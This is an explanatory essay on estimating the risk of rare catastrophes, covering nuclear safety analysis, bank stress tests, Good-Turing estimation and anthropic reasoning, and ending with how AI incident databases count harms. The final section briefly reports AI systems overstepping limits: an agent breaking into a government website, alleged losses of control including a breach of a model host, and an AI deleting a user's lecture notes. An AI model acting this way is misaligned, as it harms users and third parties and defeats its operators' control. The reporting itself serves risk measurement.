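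The rate of incidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, but the researchers found no significant change in the share that became very costly. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a later analysis of 174 events, did find a change in the distribution of losses soon after Three Mile Island. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage, so any estimate of the average loss depends heavily on that accident.

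### Choosing a scenario without a probability

Before they used probabilities, nuclear regulators relied on design-basis accidents. They specified an accident, such as a sudden break in a large cooling pipe, and required the builder to show that the plant could withstand it. This method avoids arguments about whether the accident happens once in 10,000 years or once in a million. But the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer objected in 1967 that the choice of accident was arbitrary.

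General Electric argued in the same period that regulators, in choosing which accidents to plan for, overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The accident at Three Mile Island confirmed this, although the company's own estimate for failed shutdowns had been far too low. A plant built for one severe accident may still cope with a different one. The containment building at Three Mile Island held, even though the accident was not the large pipe break that had dominated safety planning.

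Bank supervisors use scenarios similarly. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest US banks. Supervisors specified a deeper recession than forecasters expected, estimated each bank's losses and income under it, and checked how much capital would be left. They told ten of the banks to raise a combined $75 billion. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes the test as widely credited with reducing uncertainty about the banks. It adds that an important reason was the Treasury's promise of capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. The calm that followed therefore does not by itself show that the loss estimates were accurate. The Federal Reserve later made stress tests annual.

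A reverse stress test starts by assuming that a bank has failed and works backwards to possible causes, as a fault tree does. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and $200 billion of mortgages, and loses 40% of the value of each loan that defaults. Ignoring its income, the bank will use up its capital if 12.5% of the loans default. The analyst then looks for events that could cause that many defaults, such as a large fall in house prices combined with high unemployment. Before 2007, UBS rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. A reverse stress test would have required its staff to describe what could ruin the bank before they judged how plausible it was.

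### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

In 2008 two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of US mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, tested every quarter whether they could survive ten years of severe losses. Three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded in a paper published by Fannie Mae that a company meeting the standard had "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

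Congress had required a scenario based on the worst regional mortgage losses on record. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and used house prices from that part of the country. In the scenario, prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become more likely to default, and later fell to 11% below their peak. In the actual crisis, national house prices fell by 18%.

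Besides choosing a mild scenario, OFHEO relied on an outdated model. When Frame and colleagues ran the model with the actual house prices and interest rates, it still predicted that only about 0.5% of the mortgages would default over two years. For the end of 2007, the actual rate was about 2%. OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, loans for more than 90% of a home's value were four times as likely to default as loans for less than 60%. In newer data, they were 16 times as likely by the end of 2008.

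Frame and colleagues then reran the test for each quarter with data available at the time. They looked only at 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business, and compared the estimated losses with the legal minimum capital of 0.45% for guaranteed mortgages.

| Model, with OFHEO's house-price scenario | Estimated loss in the third quarter of 2008 | When the loss first exceeded 0.45% |
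|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Updated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with more variables | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

When it also included the actual fall in house prices, the best model gave a loss of 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the companies failed. That result relies on hindsight, since nobody knew in 2006 how far prices would fall. Updating the model alone would have given nearly a year's warning and required no knowledge of future prices.

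Even the improved test had a serious gap, because it covered only the loans the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. OFHEO had considered adding future loans, but it would have had to guess how many the companies would make and how risky those loans would be.

OFHEO was reluctant to update the model partly for legal and political reasons. The law required it to publish enough detail for anyone to run the test, so it printed every equation and parameter. Any important change then meant more cumbersome rule-making. Congress also set OFHEO's budget each year, and the companies it regulated spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Because the model was public, those companies could also see which risks it measured badly and take them.

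US bank supervisors now face a similar trade-off. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models behind its annual stress tests and to seek public comment on the models and scenarios. Outsiders may find errors that the Fed has missed, but banks will also find it easier to take on risks that the models underestimate. If every important change has to wait for public comment, the models may also fall behind the market, as OFHEO's did.

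### How much the modeller has to imagine

Modelling a hurricane worse than any on record takes relatively little imagination, because it will still arrive from the sea, weaken over land and tear off roofs. Modellers can simulate one by combining low pressure, an unlucky track and a crowded coast, each of which meteorologists and insurers already understand. The hardest judgment is how far to go beyond recorded values, and physics helps to set the limits.

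An engineer needs imagination to draw a fault tree. A computer can check every combination of 20 components that either work or fail, about a million in all, and may find a dangerous one that nobody had noticed, but it can't add a component or connection that the engineer left out. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, realistic odds required enough data and "imaginative engineers", which was a hard requirement to meet for an accident that had never happened.

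Rasmussen's team knew from physics that a large release of radiation required the fuel to melt, so they could work backwards from melting and look for everything that might cause it. Even so, they treated some causes badly. An engineer has a much harder task if the same harm can arise in many unrelated ways, because there is no single event to work backwards from.

Stress test scenarios can be easy to invent. Anyone at OFHEO in 2002 could have written down a 20% national fall in house prices without any data or a new theory of the housing market. It is harder to get companies, regulators and legislators to accept the cost of preparing for something they think will not happen. OFHEO based its scenario on a real regional slump, which made the test easy to defend but tied it to the past.

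Reverse stress tests partly avoid this problem because the analyst can calculate how much loss a bank can bear without knowing what would cause it. In the earlier example, a default rate of 12.5% would ruin the bank whether the cause was a recession, a flood or something nobody had thought of. But that figure does not cover failure through fraud or a run by depositors, which someone would have to think of and test separately.

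## Hazards that are missing from the list

Critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study argued that a reactor can fail in endless ways, but any analysis covers only a limited number of them. They worried that even careful engineers had missed some scenarios.

### A category for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick accepted the criticism but not the conclusion that the country shouldn't build reactors. They argued that whatever it built instead would also need a risk analysis, and that analysis would be incomplete too. But the gaps may not be equally large, which weakens their reply. A utility choosing between a familiar reactor design and a new one faces unlisted scenarios either way, but probably more with the new one.

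They also proposed adding a category called "other" to the list, containing every scenario not listed elsewhere. This makes the list logically complete, and the analyst can then ask what probability to assign to the new category. The analyst always knows that no scenario in the category has happened yet, because if one had, the engineers would have given it its own entry. Kaplan and Garrick proposed using Bayes' theorem to work out how much this evidence should affect the probability, as they did with a power plant's record of turbine trips.

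The "other" category never contains any past events, because an unlisted accident is added to the list once it happens. Suppose an analyst considers two rates of unlisted accidents equally likely, one per 100 reactor-years and one per 10,000. After 200 reactor-years without an accident, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 12%. If an unlisted accident did happen in that time, but the analyst moved it to the list and counted zero events in the "other" category, the calculation would still give 12%. If the analyst counted it as a surprise, the probability of the higher rate would rise to 93%. Part of that rate now belongs to the new entry, but the accident is also evidence that the engineers miss hazards. To estimate the rate of unlisted accidents, an analyst therefore needs a record of how often accidents happened that were not on the list at the time.

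Even a good estimate of the probability of a surprise would leave out how much damage it would do. The category could include both a stuck valve and a catastrophe, and an analyst can't use Bayes' theorem to work out how bad the next one will be.

### What a clean record can rule out

If a harm strikes each patient independently with probability p, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

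(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The same rule gives the 270 million death-free miles that a driverless car would need.

If no cases of a harm occur in a trial of 3,000 patients, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. Even if the harm were that common, one such trial in 20 would have no cases. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, the chance of no cases is 22%, and if a million people later took the drug, about 500 of them would be harmed.

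Many drugs reach the market after smaller trials. For long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends testing a drug on 1,500 people, of whom 300 to 600 take it for six months and 100 for a year. If none of them suffers a particular harm, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 500 if it appears quickly, but 3 in 100 if it takes a year to appear. The agency accepts that no trial programme can be large enough to find every risk.

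The rule is less useful for harms that also have other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients developed a liver problem, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 liver problems were expected from other causes in a group of that size, so the study also needed a comparison group.

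The rule of three can cover harms that nobody has named. If none of 3,000 patients suffers an unexplained serious illness, the combined rate of all such illnesses is probably below 1 in 1,000. But this holds only if the harm appears during the trial, in the people the researchers monitor. A trial of thalidomide that followed only the women who took it, and not their babies, could have found no serious harm even though the drug caused birth defects.

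### Estimating how often something new will turn up

Regulators can learn about types of incident that have not yet appeared from how often known types repeat. Suppose a regulator sorts 100 incident reports into 40 types.

| Times the type has occurred | Number of types | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |

Good-Turing estimation estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. Here, that is 12/100, or about 12%. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

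To see why the method works, take one report out of the pile and check whether its type appears among the other 99. For 12 of the 100 reports it doesn't, so each of those 12 would have been a surprise if it had arrived last. More formally, if a type has probability p, the expected share of incidents that are the only one of their type is the sum over all types of:

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This is also the average chance that the nth incident will be of a new type, since that type must occur in the nth incident and in none of the n − 1 before it.

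A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new types will appear in a further batch of incidents. If the new batch is t times as large as the old one, and Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the numbers of types seen once, twice and so on, the prediction is:

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For another 100 incidents, t is 1 and the formula predicts 12 − 10 + 8 − 6 + 4 = 8 new types. For another 300, it predicts 648 new types, more than twice the number of additional incidents. The formula can become unstable once the new batch is larger than the old one, which limits how far ahead a short record can be used to forecast.

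Small samples also make the basic estimate unreliable. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. It gave six different answers, three of them only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer was 3/15, or 20%. Each answer given only once adds almost seven percentage points to the estimate. The paper's correction moves the estimate towards 50% when the evidence is weak. Here it gave 20.4%, slightly closer to the true value, which the paper had assumed to be 21% for the example.

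The estimate also depends on how people sort the incidents. An analyst who divides "software fault" into ten narrower types will probably find more types that have occurred only once, and get a higher estimate. If staff instead put every unfamiliar fault under one label, as happens with many reports on medical devices, faults that occurred only once are no longer counted separately. The estimated chance of something new then falls, even though the label may contain many new faults.

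Good-Turing estimation gives no information about severity. All 12 of the types seen once might be small leaks, and the next new type might be an explosion. An analyst can't assume that new types will be about as harmful as the old ones, because catastrophic types may be much rarer and so more likely to be missing from the list.

The method also assumes that future incidents will come from the same process as past ones. Suppose the 100 incidents all involved an AI model that could only write text, and its developer then lets the model make payments and control a computer. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type could then be far higher than 12%, and the old reports can't show by how much. The estimate may also be out of date if the developer fixes the common faults, since there will then be fewer incidents and new types will make up a larger share of them.

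*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proved that even when the process stays the same and the sample is very large, no estimator can achieve a small percentage error for every possible distribution of types. The proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples, although the types still missing are 1.4 times as likely under one as under the other. Good-Turing estimation becomes accurate when the distribution has a heavy tail of rare types, because a large sample always contains many types seen once. It can fail when each type is half as likely as the one before, because only one or two types will have been seen once.

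Makers of driverless cars have to answer a version of Kaplan and Garrick's question. The SOTIF safety standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), manufacturers must show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for estimating the remaining risk but does not give the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities.

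*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if unknown hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, a manufacturer may not be able to afford to find enough of them. Suppose ten unknown hazards each occur once in a million miles. Together they occur once in 100,000 miles, and fixing nine removes 90% of the risk. With 1,000 hazards that each occur once in 100 million miles, the total risk is the same, but fixing nine removes less than 1% of it. A heavy tail can therefore make the remaining risk much more expensive to reduce, although it can also make that risk easier to estimate.

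### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A calculated risk can be too low because the analyst left out a hazard, used the wrong theory or made a mistake in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that for very small risks, the chance of such an error matters more than the calculated figure. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

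P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong is also 1 in 1,000. The total is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A lower calculated figure would therefore barely reduce the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the risk from particle colliders. If the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰ and the chance of error stayed the same, the total risk would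 still be about one in a million.

The assumed error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because it left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about.

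Ord and colleagues applied their argument to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without visible disasters, and calculated a risk below one in 500 million per year. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the calculated risk.

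The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. In the original example, the total chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000 if this number were 1 in 10, but only about 1 in 500 million if it were 1 in a million. Retraction rates don't help estimate it, because most mistakes in a safety report would not make the catastrophe likely. A physicist might use the wrong formula and still be right that a collider is harmless. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but argue that for a possible catastrophe of this size, anyone who assumes the number is tiny should have to give reasons.

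Ord and colleagues also answer several objections. Doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Their argument doesn't forbid trivial actions such as dropping a pencil, since there is no more reason to think that dropping it would destroy the world than that holding it would. Even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

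A second, independent safety argument can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. But two arguments that rely on the same theory can fail together, just as two emergency pumps can if they share a power supply. A second team that starts from the same list of hazards may catch errors in the calculation but still miss a hazard that isn't on the list.

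### Which record to count

Any case belongs to many groups, and each group may have a different record of harm. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Kaplan and Garrick proposed using the records of all plants "deemed to be 'similar'" to the plant being assessed, but someone has to decide which plants count as similar. UBS grouped mortgage securities with corporate bonds. BSE resembled scrapie, which seemed harmless to people, but it also resembled the fatal human disease kuru.

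Even an apparently objective record can give very different answers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the risk from all natural causes, including unknown ones, from how long people have survived. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. For a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is:

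e^(−μt)

With an annual extinction risk of one in 87,000, humanity would have been about ten times less likely to survive 200,000 years than with almost no risk, so they concluded that the true risk is probably lower. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about two million years old, and counting from its origin lowers the bound tenfold, to one in 870,000.

The longer record contains more evidence, but it counts the survival of the genus as humanity's survival. The genus survived the extinction of the Neanderthals, so this record leaves out the kind of event whose rate the researchers want to know. The shorter record avoids this problem but gives a weaker bound. Choosing between them requires judgment, though an analyst can at least calculate the risk for several plausible groups and check whether the decision would change.

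Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that neither bound applies to risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war. A new technology has a much shorter record. Ten years without a catastrophe can rule out only annual risks above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore understate the risk of such catastrophes.

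In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. The chance of an eruption that people survive is 5%, and the chance of no eruption is 50%. People who are alive afterwards will therefore find an eruption in their past with this probability:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 1/11, or about 9%

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as survivors would estimate from their records. If nobody could survive an eruption, those records would never contain one. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no reason for confidence about events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

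Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias could affect their own bound. They modelled several ways in which early humans might have become able to study their past. If this ability depended on one chance development, such as the origin of language, the bounds changed by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely in any short period, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would usually have developed the ability quickly and would see a short record. The long human record is therefore evidence against such a high extinction rate. The bias was severe only if the ability took a nearly fixed and very long time to develop, which the researchers thought implausible.

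Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that in such cases there is no bias to correct. The figure of 5.5 is right for someone who knows the true risk and wants to predict what survivors will find. But a geologist has to estimate the risk from what survivors found. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption. This record is about 72 times as likely if the chance of an eruption is 1/11 per period as if it is 1/2. Humanity's chance of surviving that eruption is 10% in both cases, so it cancels out, and the best estimate is still the observed rate of one in 11.

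Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the same history from a safe distance. Unlike a human, the Martian could have seen humanity die out. But both have the same evidence about volcanoes, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same conclusion. The dispute is therefore about whether our existence is evidence that the risk is low, or something an analyst should take for granted before looking at the record. Thomas treats it as evidence, which seems right, since a long history without extinction is more likely when extinction is rare.

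Thomas's argument is not a reason to ignore ordinary survivorship bias. A researcher who picks ten centenarians and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack has learned nothing about whether their diet is healthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence that their diet was healthy. Similarly, a loss database supplied only by surviving banks will leave out the losses that destroyed other banks.

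The dispute also affects the collider example. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that its safety report had ignored observer selection. Ord and colleagues cite this omission as a demonstrated flaw in an important risk argument, but if Thomas is right, it wasn't a flaw. Even with their correction, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

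Other evidence can sometimes settle the matter. Astronomers can count asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and their number doesn't depend on whether anyone survived past impacts. The Moon also preserves craters better than the Earth. However, scientists can't yet date enough of the Moon's craters precisely, and most of the largest come from an early period of unusually heavy bombardment.

### Taleb's case against estimating rare events

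Nassim Taleb, the former trader who wrote *The Black Swan* (2007), has long argued that people should not rely on estimated probabilities of extreme events. In finance and many other fields, a few such events cause most of the damage. They are too rare for past records to show how often they occur, and small errors in a model of the tail can cause enormous errors in the estimated loss. Taleb advises limiting the damage that an unforeseen event could do instead of trying to predict it.

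His best-known example is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for 1,000 days and then kills. Each meal makes the turkey more confident that the farmer is its friend. The rule of three would have justified less confidence, since 1,000 safe days are compatible with a daily risk as high as 3 in 1,000, which implies a 67% chance of death within a year. But even this estimate is valid only if the risk is the same every day, and the farmer had planned to kill the turkey on the last day.

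Ord and colleagues reject the idea that small probabilities cannot be calculated. They note that it would be impossible to run lotteries if nobody could correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. This is true, but it has limited relevance to new technologies, because lottery organisers know every possible outcome of the lottery they designed, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a new technology can fail.

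Mossel and Ohannessian's results support parts of both positions. No method can estimate the chance of something new without assumptions about the distribution, which is close to Taleb's complaint. But Good-Turing estimation works when the distribution has a heavy tail, and Mossel and Ohannessian cite Taleb in support of the idea that heavy tails make rare events easier to predict. They estimate the probability of an unseen event, not its size. Taleb's objection is much stronger for estimates of size, since the average loss from a pandemic or a bank failure can depend almost entirely on how far the tail extends.

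His advice also works better for some hazards than for others. The containment building at Three Mile Island held during an accident different from the one its designers had planned for, and a bank can hold enough capital to survive losses whose cause nobody foresaw. But people can limit their exposure only if they know which one matters, and nobody in 1950 had a reason to limit the total amount of CFCs in the air. Protection also costs money, so an engineer who can afford either a stronger containment building or a second power supply still needs a rough estimate of which would prevent more harm.

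## What the record of AI harm can and cannot show

Researchers counting AI harms have no official record like the census of US road deaths, so they mostly use two public collections built from news reports. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

### How the two databases count

McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on it in late 2018. The aviation and nuclear power industries systematically collected records of their failures, while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Anyone can submit a published account of a harm or near harm to the database, and editors decide whether to accept it.

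The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that in aviation, a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. The database's editors have no fixed definition like this because computer scientists and philosophers still disagree about what counts as AI, so they follow a set of rules that grows as new cases come in.

By late September 2026, entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1697. Each entry adds one to the count, but the incidents vary enormously in size. One entry describes scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. Another covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake.

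The count also depends on what the editors choose to look for. They added 148 entries from May to July 2026, and at least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political manipulation. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that fake election videos in Kosovo prompted him to search older local news. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some of the new entries describe old events, including an earthquake warning that failed in 2023.

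The OECD uses software instead of editors to identify AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, then labels each article about it separately, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these.

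In November 2026 the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The hazards included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts, and a forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years. One incident was the deletion of a law professor's lecture notes by Anthropic's model Claude, though the professor later recovered them. Another was a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs. AIM's software classified it as an incident on the grounds that the cuts violated labour rights, though redundancies are often lawful.

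The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may count later coverage as a new incident. On 10 November it listed Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident, because an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June.

The OECD says its system finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day, but elsewhere on the same page it gives the figure as 30. Even the lower figure amounts to about 3,650 a year. The AI Incident Database logged 346 cases in 2025, according to a Cybernews count that TechRound reports. Both sources record events in the same world, so the tenfold difference must come from how they collect and define cases.

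### Deepfakes in the news, copyright in court

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research organisation, compared reported incidents with lawsuits in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026. Both datasets cover generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Hinton (2026) reports their results in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Of 713 public incidents in the AI Incident Database, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes (fake or altered media that imitate real people). Of 249 lawsuits in a separate litigation database, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

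The two lists differ because an event has to meet different conditions to get onto each one. A journalist can recognise a fake video of a president, explain it in a sentence and show it to readers. A lawsuit requires someone who can prove a loss and a defendant who can pay. The victim of a deepfake scam may never learn who the scammer was, but an author whose book a developer copied knows whom to sue. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

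Harms that pass neither test are missing from both lists. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that businesses that use AI barely appear in the data. This could mean that they suffer few losses, or that they settle complaints quietly, as a company whose chatbot gives customers wrong prices would have good reason to do.

AI developers also know of incidents that nobody else has seen. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*), along with its own framework for reporting such cases (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Two months later California sued the company over 80 incidents in which the state says OpenAI lost control of its AI systems. They include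 a July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). From May to July the AI Incident Database added only 11 entries on AI agents and cybersecurity, for all companies combined.

Even an incident that becomes public may not fit the available categories. The OECD sorts harm into types such as death, injury, economic loss and damage to reputation, but has no type for an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Its software classified the Australian break-in as "public interest" and "reputational". A separate field records how independently the AI acted, so an analyst who knew to look there could find such cases.

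Neither list helps much in estimating the risk of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, such as an epidemic that someone starts with an AI model's help. None of RAND's 713 incidents was such an epidemic. If an analyst treats them as 713 independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/713, or about 0.4%, on the chance that any one incident is such an epidemic. At 346 incidents a year, that would still allow about 1.5 such epidemics a year. The calculation is also misguided, because hardly any of those incidents could have started an epidemic, and recording more incidents such as deepfake scams would provide no more evidence about the danger.

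### What to divide by

A count of reports can rise while AI becomes safer. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026), a professor of management, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. The quantity people want is:

harms per use = reports / (share of harms reported × amount of use)

Suppose reports rise from 200 to 300 in a year.

| What else changed | Change in harms per use |
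|---|---|
| Nothing | up 50% |
| Use doubled | down 25% |
| Use doubled, and so did the share of harms reported | down 63% |
| Use doubled, and the share reported halved | up 50% |

The OECD's page reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts incidents into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares measure what journalists write about. If a new model's release doubles the amount of AI news, the share of incidents will fall even if the harm stays the same.

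Santoro treats driverless cars as an exception because companies and regulators know how many miles the cars drive. For deepfakes, nobody has agreed on what to count, which could be files made, people who see them, or occasions when one could deceive someone. About 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI has shaped.

Medicine has better records, but researchers still have to choose a unit for measuring the rate of harm. Suppose that in one year a hospital's AI systems produce a million outputs, doctors act on 50,000 AI recommendations, AI plays some part in 5,000 visits, and ten of those patients come to harm. The rate is one in 100,000 outputs, one in 5,000 decisions or one in 500 visits. Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their record systems flagged them, which most don't yet do.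 He also wants separate rates by race, sex and insurance status, since an average can hide a danger to one group. None of these rates would show that AI caused the harm, because that would require comparing patients whose care involved AI with similar patients whose care did not.

Santoro advises a project by the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact that tries to estimate how widely people use each type of AI and how often it does harm. The project would then classify types of incident as rare, spreading fast or endemic. MIT already uses language models to sort the database's entries, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compares eight models with two expert reviewers. Better sorting will make the counts more consistent but won't measure how widely people use each type of AI.

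Chatbot developers know how many conversations their models hold. Williams and colleagues could give rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 ChatGPT conversations because they had access to the conversations. If developers had to publish the total, outsiders could at least divide the number of recorded harms by a figure of the right order of magnitude. The unit would still be crude, since a model that answers one question and an agent that works unsupervised for hours would each count as one conversation.

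### Reporting in nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares the reporting systems of nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. AI relies on independent databases, while eight of the nine industries have more than that. A reporting system can help an industry learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them, but it rarely does both well, because people don't volunteer information that could get them fined.

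Compulsory reporting mainly serves the second aim, but it can also change behaviour. When US states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the companies took more care. The wording of the reporting duty also matters. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

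The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports from pilots and other aviation staff since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. Many describe near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't.

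Near misses are valuable mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harms. Suppose an AI developer has three harmful incidents and 900 near misses a year, and introduces a safeguard that prevents a fifth of both. Near misses should fall from about 900 to 720, far more than chance would explain. Harmful incidents would fall from an average of 3 to 2.4, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

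Near misses can help estimate the risk of disasters only if both have the same causes. An agent that breaks into a website during a test may well have the same fault as one that later shuts down a hospital, but a chatbot that invents a legal citation probably has little in common with one that helps to make a weapon. People must also report near misses at a steady rate, which a voluntary system can't guarantee, as reports of drug side effects show.

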